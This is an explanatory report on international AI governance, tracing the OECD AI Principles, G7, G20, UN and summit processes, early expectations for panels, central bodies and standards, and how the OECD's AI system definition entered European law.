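# From the OECD AI Principles to the AI Safety Summits: What Became of Early Hopes for Global AI Governance

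## The institutions, and how voluntary international rules work

Global AI governance means the rules, promises and definitions for artificial intelligence that governments agree on with each other or through international bodies. Nearly all of it is voluntary. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the OECD AI Principles, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 to bring officials and experts together, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most capable AI models, the first in a series that has continued alongside the work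 of the older bodies.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites an inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, before the summits began, compared with 154 from national authorities. Such a count gives a page of principles the same weight as a treaty negotiation, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the initiatives bind states. A better measure is what each body can make a state do, which is usually very little for the four bodies that matter most to this history.

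### What the four main bodies can require

The OECD has 38 member countries, each with an ambassador on its governing Council. The Council can pass Decisions, which according to the OECD bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding but carry an expectation that adhering governments will do their best to follow them. The AI Principles are a Recommendation. In practice the two differ less than this suggests. Instituto Talanoa's policy brief *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) points out that the OECD has no sanctions for breaching either, which leaves only pressure from peers who can see how one another are doing. The OECD has more leverage over countries that want to join. According to its *Members and partners*, OECD committees review each candidate's willingness and ability to implement the organisation's legal instruments.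 China is not a member. It is one of five "Key Partners", with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which take part in policy discussions and surveys but have no seat on the Council.

The Group of Seven (G7) is even looser, with no charter or secretariat. Its members are the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the European Union takes part. China is also outside the G7. Whichever country holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda, so a project started by one host depends on later hosts to continue it. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, G7 decisions are not legally binding, but the members' combined weight leads other countries to take notice. That weight depends on the seven agreeing, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* notes that their leaders failed to produce a joint final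 communiqué in both 2025 and 2026.

China belongs to the Group of Twenty (G20), which brings together nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are also members. Like the G7, the G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G20*. It decides by consensus, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* adds that carrying out its agreements depends on each government's political will. The G20 gave countries outside the OECD a way to endorse AI principles based on the OECD's. When G20 leaders welcomed such a set of principles in June 2019, the Chinese government endorsed wording drawn from a text it had not had a vote on.

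Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, and each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly passes most resolutions by consensus after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It can only make recommendations to states, but it can set up new bodies and forums. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the OECD sent suggestions in April 2026, ahead of a first meeting planned for July. The fifteen-member Security Council is the only UN organ whose decisions member states must carry out, according to the Norwegian government's *Security Council*. Its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can each veto a substantive decision. A binding rule on AI could therefore pass the Council only if neither country vetoed it.

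### Soft law and norm-building

Soft law is the usual name for rules that governments or companies agree to but that do not legally bind them. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, place it on a spectrum between binding treaties and plain politics, and they count a promise as soft law when it leads other states to expect certain conduct. One of their borderline cases is SALT II, an arms treaty that President Jimmy Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979. The United States never ratified it, and Ronald Reagan's administration said it would not try to, but promised to keep to the treaty as long as the Soviets did. Both sides did so for several years.

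States sometimes bargain at length over a text and then declare it non-binding, which large private firms seldom do with important final agreements. Guzman and Meyer offer several explanations, two of which fit AI well. First, breaking a binding rule damages a state's reputation and invites retaliation, and the other side gains nothing from these losses, so states that foresee some breaches may prefer a weaker promise. Second, a soft rule is easier to revise or abandon when nobody knows whether it will still make sense in a few years. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that soft arrangements are easier to reach and require governments to give up less sovereignty.

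The OECD's definition of an "AI system" shows how quickly voluntary rules can be revised. A committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The Kyoto Protocol, a binding treaty on greenhouse gases, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The comparison favours voluntary rules because editing one definition is a much smaller task than agreeing a treaty, but AI changes fast enough for the difference in speed to matter. The drawback of voluntary rules is that a government can just as easily drop one it finds inconvenient.

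Much of the early international work on AI was norm-building, which meant getting governments to agree on shared words and expectations before, or instead of, binding rules. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, distinguishes norm-setting from enforcing standards or restrictions. A body can be good at setting norms without having any means of enforcement. But a norm without penalties can still come to matter, usually by one of three routes.

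One way voluntary international rules gain force is that legislators copy them into law. Legislators need definitions, and using text that dozens of governments have already accepted leaves them less to argue about. The OECD keeps a list of official documents that cite its AI work, and the list includes the December 2023 announcement of the political deal on the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI. Once a phrase is in a statute, courts and regulators can enforce it, but they can enforce only what legislators chose to copy.

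Voluntary rules can also work through reporting and peer pressure. An international body collects and publishes information on what its members do, and relies on governments not wanting to compare badly with one another. When the OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, it instructed its Digital Policy Committee, a group of officials, to report on how governments were putting it into practice after five years and regularly thereafter. The committee reported in 2024 that the adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained fully relevant. The committee was assessing a text it had itself proposed, and its findings put little pressure on governments that are slow to act.

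Researchers at Arizona State University, whose findings appear in the OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, argue that voluntary schemes need incentives. They cite video-game publishers, who set up an age-rating system to avoid government intervention. The researchers found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019. About 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 programmes were certification or similar voluntary schemes.

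The slowest route is for a non-binding text to become a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding resolution in 1948, and states did not agree on the two binding covenants that grew out of it until 1966. A treaty on AI came sooner. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a convention on AI that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly calls the first international treaty of its kind. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and many states that supported a norm when it was voluntary may not ratify the treaty.

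### Wide membership against strict rules

Cihon and his co-authors call this problem the dilemma of breadth and depth. Agreements with more demanding rules tend to have fewer members. Climate policy is the standard example. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries, which averaged a five per cent cut from 1990 levels, according to InforMEA's *Kyoto Protocol*. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Negotiators in Paris in 2015 wanted the United States to join, and they knew that the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty with hard obligations. So they settled on a system of "pledge and review" with few legal duties, which an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined, but only temporarily, and the weaker rules applied to every member.

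Cihon and colleagues expect an AI body to face the same choice and have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". AI adds a further difficulty because the small groups of like-minded states, where strict rules should be easiest to agree on, leave out China, one of the two countries whose developers such rules most need to reach. The UN includes China, but the common ground there is narrow. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observe that the United States and China supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, but their direct cooperation stayed tentative and went little further than avoiding accidental conflict from autonomous weapons.

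Governments have responded by using many forums at once. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements on one subject, with none in charge of the others. The usual contrast is trade, which is centred on the World Trade Organization. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would continue to be governed this way. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) judged the existing complex weak but thought strengthening it was more realistic than replacing it.

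Scholars disagree about how much it matters that governance is spread across many bodies. Poorer states and civil-society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting, and bodies that do not answer to one another can undermine each other's work. For years the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases. But a single central institution is slow to build and hard to repair, and if it fails, the whole system fails. Kerry and colleagues go further and treat duplication as a strength, since several bodies trying different things amount to a natural experiment. That argument is persuasive as long as somebody compares the results and drops what does not work, but nobody in a regime complex is responsible for doing so.

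### Frontier AI

Frontier AI, which some official texts call "advanced AI", means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a few years later. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, unlike a system built for one task such as scoring loan applications.

Until 2023 governments mostly treated AI as one broad subject, and the failures that made news came from particular uses of it. Tallberg and colleagues cite an Australian scheme for detecting mistaken social security payments, which issued 400,000 wrongful debts that the government had to cancel. They also cite a Dutch algorithm that led to wrongful demands for families to repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty and brought down the government. In both cases a public authority ran the system under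 national law, and national politics could deal with it. In 2020 Cihon and his co-authors suggested that a central body might cover "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the main intergovernmental texts of those years had no separate category for it.

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kerry and his co-authors call the release a watershed that set off a wave of policy work in national governments and international organisations, and they describe features of the underlying models that older approaches handled badly. Developers could not fully predict what a new model would be able to do, and the ability to write computer code had surprised the people who built the model. Only a few companies in a few countries could afford to build one. The same ability could also be used for both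 good and harm, as with AI that predicts how proteins fold, which helps to find drugs but could also help to design a biological weapon. If the danger lies in the model itself, it makes sense to examine the model and its developer before anyone puts it to a particular use. That was a different task from writing principles for all AI, and it made a handful of companies necessary parties to any agreement.

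The response came within months. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for "superintelligence" modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. In May the G7 opened its Hiroshima process, which led to a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the Bletchley summit followed in November. The timing makes ChatGPT the most likely trigger, but its makers were issuing warnings about AI at the same time, and timing alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

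### Main events since 2016

| Date | Body or host | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OECD | Holds a foresight forum on AI, the start of its policy work on the subject |
| December 2018 | Canada and France | Announce plans for an International Panel on AI |
| May 2019 | OECD | Adopts the OECD AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 | Welcomes AI principles drawn from the OECD's |
| February 2020 | OECD | Launches its AI Policy Observatory |
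| June 2020 | GPAI | Begins work, with the OECD as host |
| November 2021 | UNESCO | Adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | G7 | Starts the Hiroshima process |
| October 2023 | UN | Secretary-General appoints an advisory body on AI |
| October 2023 | G7 | Publishes principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| November 2023 | United Kingdom | Hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
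| November 2023 | OECD | Revises its definition of an AI system |
| March 2024 | UN | General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI proposed by the United States |
| May 2024 | OECD | Updates the AI Principles |
| May 2024 | South Korea | Hosts the Seoul summit with the United Kingdom |
| July 2024 | UN | General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI proposed by China |
| July 2024 | GPAI and OECD | Merge their work on AI |
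| September 2024 | Council of Europe | Opens its AI convention for signature |
| September 2024 | UN | General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
| February 2025 | France | Hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| August 2025 | UN | General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| February 2026 | India | Hosts the next summit in the series, in New Delhi |
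| February 2026 | GPAI | Grows to 46 members as Malta and Saudi Arabia join |
| July 2026 | UN | Planned date of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

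## What was expected of these processes between 2019 and 2021

Alexander (2019) announced American support for the OECD AI Principles in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, calling the agreement the "first significant step in a global approach" to AI. People who followed the subject had four main ideas about what might follow. General principles might become law, and a panel of experts might give governments a shared view of the facts. A central body, probably under the UN, might coordinate policy, and international standards might bring AI laboratories to adopt safety practices. The OECD itself suggested little more than that its principles would influence legislation. Canada and France backed the expert panel, and researchers supplied most of the detail on the central body and laboratory standards.

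### Principles that harden into law

When the OECD announced its AI Principles, it pointed to the influence of its earlier standards. The announcement, carried in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), said the OECD's privacy guidelines underlay many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Those guidelines, adopted in September 1980, were the first privacy principles that governments had agreed on internationally. The announcement also mentioned the OECD's principles of corporate governance, which the G20 had endorsed and which had become a benchmark for investors and policymakers. All 36 OECD members at the time and six other countries had signed up to the AI Principles, and the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said they would be a "global reference point for trustworthy AI".

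The hope was that governments would first agree on a short list of values, worded generally enough for all of them to accept. OECD experts would then write practical guidance, governments would work the list into their national strategies, and legislators would copy its wording into statutes. If enough countries passed similar statutes, they would have a common rule without negotiating a treaty.

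In an interview for Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020), Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described what she hoped would follow from the OECD AI Principles, without giving dates. In the short term, she hoped governments would base their AI strategies on the principles and write rules for buying, testing and monitoring the AI they used themselves. International standards for applying the principles would come next. In the long term, she hoped for strong regulation in every sector, including international law against unacceptable uses of AI.

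The history of the OECD's privacy principles suggests that its AI Principles could take decades to have much force. Peter Cihon, a researcher at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, wrote in United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* in July 2019 that the privacy principles had taken nearly 40 years to get "substantive teeth". Even then, it took action by the European Union, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. On the same timetable, the AI Principles would reach that point in the late 2050s. A 2021 OECD Council document is more positive, crediting the privacy guidelines with significantly influencing legislation and policy over four decades. Both accounts can be right, since a text can shape the wording of laws long before anyone enforces them strictly.

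There was also no guarantee that soft law would ever become binding. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) observed that soft law sometimes prepares the way for binding rules, but in many other cases stays soft because that suits the parties. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, the paper described three obstacles to turning international norms into national practice. Governments may disagree about what the problem is. A group with influence at home but no seat in the international talks may refuse to accept the result. Negotiators often reach agreement by using vague language, which each country then implements in its own way. The AI Principles were especially vulnerable to this last problem. They say that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe", but a regulator cannot fine anyone under that phrase until someone decides how safe a system must be.

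### A shared view of the facts

The expert panel that Canada and France announced in December 2018 had an obvious model in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published climate research and reports on it to governments. The reasoning was that governments could not agree on what to do about AI while they had different ideas of what it could do. A panel would collect the evidence and publish a common assessment, so that negotiators could start from the same facts and argue only about the response.

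The fullest early description of an Intergovernmental Panel on AI came in February 2019 from Kemp, Cihon and five colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, advised a panel that the UN Secretary-General had set up the year before under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. They saw a "dire need" to measure and forecast progress in AI. Their proposed body would track what AI systems could do across a range of mental and economic tasks, survey how organisations used algorithms to make decisions, and study possible effects on jobs. It would publish an assessment every three years, with quick reports on particular issues in between.

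Kemp and colleagues welcomed the Canadian and French plan but wanted it to become fully intergovernmental eventually and to cover weapons, which it left out. They also warned that the panel's access to information would need careful design. Access was a serious difficulty because much of what matters about a new AI model is known only to the company that built it, whereas climate scientists mostly publish their data. Reporting every three years was also slow for AI. A panel that reported early in 2022 would not have been due to report again until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out.

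Expectations of the panel fell quickly. In July 2019, Cihon still expected France and Canada to launch it at the G7 meeting that August. By February 2020, Cihon and colleagues were describing an American veto and continuing OECD talks on a replacement, which led to GPAI.

### A central body for AI policy

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a central body to address conflicts between national laws. AI products cross borders, so a company or user soon falls under several inconsistent sets of rules. Pressure then builds for an international solution, but by that time each country has its own laws and agencies to defend. They concluded that governments should coordinate from the start, through an International Artificial Intelligence Organization where officials, companies and academics would meet and set standards. They compared the situation to the financial crisis, which had caught regulators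 unprepared, and thought the stakes with AI were higher. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) renewed the proposal two years later.

Kemp and colleagues wanted the central body to be part of the UN system or closely linked to it. They suggested a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization (WTO), or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme. Rules on AI were already accumulating in unconnected places, such as the shipping regulator and the convention on road traffic. The new body would coordinate these efforts, find problems that nobody was dealing with and get governments to negotiate on them, as the Environment Programme had done before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

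They went further and proposed a publicly funded UN research organisation that would build AI in the public interest and study how to make AI techniques safer. Voting would follow the model of the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments. The body would revise its principles every three years.

The Global Solutions Initiative, a think-tank network that works on G20 policy, published a proposal for a smaller variant, a G20 coordinating committee on AI. Its appeal was that it would include both the United States and China without needing the consent of nearly 200 states. But *Mapping global AI governance* (Schmitt, 2021) reported in August 2021 that no such committee had been formed.

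These proposals depended on powerful states giving some authority to the new body, but offered little reason for them to do so. Kemp and colleagues, for example, explained in some detail what a UN regime would do, but not why the United States or China would want to join one.

### Safety standards inside the laboratory

The existing bodies that write technical standards offered a way to govern AI globally without creating a new institution. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, had a joint committee on AI, and the IEEE, an engineers' association, was writing its own AI standards. Such bodies are best known for standards such as those for Wi-Fi and the dimensions of shipping containers. Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that they could also spread safe ways of developing AI.

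Experts from companies, universities and governments would first agree on a procedure. Standards bodies require consensus but not unanimity, and normally publish within four years of starting work. A published standard is voluntary, but organisations have several reasons to adopt it. Governments write standards into regulations and purchasing contracts, as the US Department of Defense already did when buying software. Under WTO rules, member states must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Multinational companies impose standards on their suppliers and often find it cheaper to follow one procedure worldwide. Compliance can also lower insurance premiums and give some protection in lawsuits. Cihon also expected that researchers who had to follow a safety procedure every time would come to treat it as a normal part of the job.

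He proposed starting with a checklist. Before beginning a project, researchers would write down exactly what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust and how they would check its behaviour. Later standards could define high-risk projects, set safeguards for each level of risk and have outside auditors certify laboratories, perhaps with live monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. A separate standard would measure what AI systems could do, so that governments could one day refer to it in an agreement.

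Evidence suggested that companies would pay to follow a voluntary standard. In 2017, ISO's environmental management standard had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon admitted that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems and took this as a guide to what AI standards could achieve.

Laboratory research was harder to govern through standards. Companies adopt a Wi-Fi standard because their products are worth more when they work with everyone else's. But a safety standard burdens the company that follows it and mainly benefits others, so someone has to enforce it. The WTO agreement covers products and their related processes but not fundamental research, and customers have little reason to ask how early experiments were run. Cihon found no precedent for standards governing fundamental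 research, and thought one on safety was unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Few researchers were making that effort. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that fed into the ISO and IEC work, and none sat on the British one.

One advantage of this route was that China took part. Both China and the United States had wanted to lead the ISO and IEC committee on AI. They settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing. Of the four expectations, this one relied on the best-tested mechanisms, but they had never been applied where they were most needed.

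### The observatory and "AI nationalism"

Newman had a more modest hope for the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. She worried about "AI nationalism", in which governments treat AI as a race and go their own way. They may cut corners on safety and accountability to get ahead, and the resulting distrust could encourage them to turn AI into weapons. Her 2020 report for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity presented the observatory as a possible way to counter this. Officials writing AI policy were short of evidence, measurements and examples from other countries. If they all got these from the observatory, their policies would have more in common and they would know more about what other governments were doing.

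Her argument applies better to governments that do not know which safety rules are useful than to governments that are competing with each other. A government may know that a rule is useful and still drop it because a competitor has no such rule, though it is unclear how often this happens. Cihon also feared a race to the bottom, but noted that researchers seldom observe such races because policies and corporate investments change slowly. He thought the stakes in AI might overcome this inertia. Newman expected countries with different political and economic systems to keep applying the same principles differently.

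### What researchers worried about long-term risk expected

Some researchers were mainly concerned that advanced AI might cause human extinction or permanently damage humanity's prospects. Their writing from these years gives little sign that they welcomed the OECD and GPAI as the beginnings of a solution. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out his priorities in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) without mentioning either body.

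Dafoe considered international control of AI one of the most important problems in the field. But he predicted that any blueprint drafted many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", citing the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. When governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things nobody could have planned for, such as bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few American officials. Dafoe therefore thought it more important to prepare people than to draft plans. He estimated that about 80% of the value of research on AI governance came from the expertise, contacts and credibility that researchers built up, rather than from their written findings.

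Dafoe also explained why people with similar fears might value international bodies differently. Anyone who expects a single, vastly superior AI system soon has reason to concentrate on the few groups that might build it. If AI instead spreads through society as electricity did, the dangers are more diffuse and existing institutions matter more. He took both possibilities seriously and wanted a wide range of work, so his silence about the OECD more likely reflects low priority than hostility.

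Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, was more positive about the new bodies, but only for a limited role. The OECD and GPAI appeared "well placed" to support soft governance, but the binding rules that governments were starting to consider would need specialised institutions, which might be quicker and cheaper to build from scratch than to convert from old ones. Stix wanted governments to choose carefully, because institutions are hard to change once they exist and tend to constrain what comes after them. Stix also argued that the kind of coordinating body other researchers were proposing can promote only the interests its members share, takes longer to reach an understanding as more members join, and tends to follow the line set by its best-resourced participants.

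Kemp and his co-authors were more ambitious for the UN, and they also worried about catastrophe. One problem they listed was a machine that could match an average human at most mental and economic tasks and could do enormous damage if its aims differed from society's. Researchers with this concern therefore held different views of international institutions, and the most hopeful placed their hopes in bodies that did not yet exist.

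### The case for doubt

Cihon, Maas and Kemp, three of the seven people who wrote the UN submission, published a much more cautious paper on the subject a year later. They compared centralised and scattered arrangements in trade, climate, labour and other fields, and found that neither was better in general.

The best argument for a central body was that it could have political power. WTO rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with them. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, can discuss almost anything to do with the internet but has no mandate even to consolidate principles. A strong AI organisation might influence neighbouring fields as the WTO has done. But Cihon and colleagues recognised that the WTO had American support from the start and may only have formalised power that already existed. If so,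 a similar AI body without that support would not have the same influence.

One argument against centralising AI governance was that negotiations would be slow. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Negotiations over new technologies tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. Once created, a central body can also be hard to reform or vulnerable to lobbying. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful companies can also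 afford to send people to every meeting when governance is spread across many institutions. There was also a fear that a conspicuous failure would discredit better proposals for years.

On breadth and depth, they noted that the states leading in AI might be the most averse to regulating it. They suggested breaking a large agreement into smaller ones. For autonomous weapons, there could be separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, and a major power might ratify one or two of them even if it would reject the whole package. The risk is that it would ratify the ones that require the least change from it.

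Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN's trade and development conference to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker parties can occasionally use the same tactic, as when campaigners against landmines gave up on a stalled UN forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty elsewhere. In AI, the American veto had already pushed the proposed expert panel from the G7 to the OECD. Leading companies had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

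The authors forecast that governance would remain fragmented for the time being. It has done so for longer than that phrase implies, and Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, still used the word in July 2026. Predicting that nothing much will change is a fairly safe bet, however, and the more useful part of the paper is a method for telling whether fragmentation is doing harm. It has three parts:

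- **Conflict:** how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another.
- **Coordination:** whether the bodies take steps to complement one another, for example through joint projects.
- **Catalyst:** whether the system organises itself to deal with problems that no body covers. The authors' examples were AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that outperform people at every task.

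Researchers could look for answers by surveying experts, mapping which bodies cite which, and comparing texts with software. The paper suggested that the OECD's observatory or the board that coordinates UN agencies might review the results regularly, although each would be assessing a system that included its own organisation. The catalyst question is the most demanding of the three, because international bodies can avoid contradicting one another, and even cooperate warmly, while none of them acts on the most dangerous systems.

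### A regime centred on the OECD

By 2021 there were enough AI governance initiatives for Schmitt to map the main ones by whether states led them and whether they used existing institutions. He found that most of the work was happening inside existing organisations, and almost none of it involved binding legislation. The field was still fragmented but had begun to centre on the OECD. The G20's endorsement had extended the OECD's principles to China and Russia, and GPAI, which the OECD hosted, had also adopted them.

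This was good news for anyone who wanted a common vocabulary, but it gave little indication of whether the vocabulary would lead to enforceable rules. The OECD's influence came from its expertise and its ability to set norms and agendas. Schmitt suggested that governments might have let international organisations take the lead only because the work was abstract, and might pull back once it turned to regulation. He thought a binding agreement at the Council of Europe was unlikely, partly because its members, which then included Russia, had opposing interests. Russia left the Council in 2022, and the Council's AI convention opened for signature in 2024.

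### Expectations and measures of success

Few of these hopes came with a stated test, but the mechanisms behind them suggest what to look for.

| Expectation | What would count as success | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Principles harden into law | Statutes or treaties take definitions or duties from the principles, and courts or regulators enforce them | National strategies that cite the principles |
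| An expert panel gives governments a shared view of the facts | Regular independent assessments that the United States, China and others accept as a starting point for talks | Reports that negotiators do not use |
| A central body coordinates policy | One organisation with a mandate to settle overlaps and start negotiations on neglected problems | Another forum alongside the existing ones |
| Standards carry safety practice into laboratories | Outside auditors check leading developers against an international standard that covers research as well as products | Standards for finished products, or rules that each company writes for itself |
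| The OECD observatory counters AI nationalism | Governments keep or raise safety requirements because of evidence from other countries | A well-used database with no visible effect on competition |
| A fragmented system organises itself | Existing bodies avoid conflicting rules, divide up the work and take on the risks of the most capable AI | Friendly cooperation that leaves those risks uncovered |

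## How the OECD AI Principles spread into law and into the G7's code for advanced AI

The OECD wrote its AI Principles in about a year. In May 2018 its digital economy committee decided to form an expert group, which came to include more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil-society groups and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. According to the OECD, the committee based its draft on the group's final paper and approved that draft at a special meeting in March. On 22 May 2019 the OECD Council adopted the text, and 42 countries signed up to it.

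### Five principles and five policies

The Recommendation has two parts. The first sets out five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, from design to operation. AI actors should use the technology to benefit people and the planet, and should respect human rights and democratic values. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. They should make their systems robust, secure and safe, and be accountable for how those systems work.

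The second part recommends that governments do five things: invest in AI research, build digital infrastructure and ways of sharing data, help new systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for changes in their jobs, and cooperate with one another. Regulation is a small part of these recommendations. Governments should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI" and consider controlled environments for trying out new systems. The OECD wanted to promote AI as well as restrain it, which probably made the text easier for governments to accept.

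The passage on safety matters most for later arguments about frontier AI. AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", whether in normal use or foreseeable misuse. Under a further clause, AI actors should manage risk systematically at every stage. But the OECD set no threshold for unreasonable risk. Testing appears only in the definition of a system's lifecycle, as "verification and validation", and nothing requires a developer to finish it before release or to let an outsider see the results. The duties also fall on AI actors "based on their roles", and the OECD did not name any developer or type of developer. A company that trains a large model and a shop that uses it in a chatbot could each argue that the other was responsible for a particular risk.

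Companies cannot adhere to the Recommendation themselves. *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the Recommendation as applying mainly to governments. The OECD therefore depends on governments to turn the principles into rules that companies must follow.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. The OECD (2024) counted 46 at the end of 2023, made up of its 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. It now counts 47. A much bigger expansion came within weeks of adoption, when G20 leaders met in Osaka in June 2019 and welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Those leaders included China's and Russia's, though neither country was on the OECD's list of adherents at the end of 2023. The OECD reviews how its adherents carry out the Recommendation, but the G20 has no secretariat that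 could do the same, so China and Russia accepted the principles without agreeing to a review of how they carry them out.

### How one definition reached European law

The definition of an "AI system" is the clearest case of OECD wording entering binding law. The definition matters because it determines which products a law covers.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This described a system for scoring loan applications well enough, but it fit a chatbot poorly. An essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and nobody writes down all the objectives of a model that learns from a vast amount of text. The OECD changed the wording in November 2023 and gives a reason for each edit.

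| Part of the definition | 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system's objectives may be implicit |
| Input | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives" | Either humans or machines may provide the input |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Generative AI produces content |
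| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clarity, and alignment with other international processes |
| Later changes | "varying levels of autonomy" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep evolving after release |

The European Union and the Council of Europe were both preparing binding texts when the OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023. The OECD describes that year as a "window of opportunity" for the revision. According to its 2024 review of the Recommendation, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both adopted the updated definition. EU negotiators reached their political deal on the Act only a month after the OECD changed its wording.

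Influence seems to have run in both directions. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international processes. NIST, the American standards agency, had been using a simpler description of the AI lifecycle in its guidance on AI risk, as had the OECD in some of its later work. In 2024 the OECD simplified its official description too.

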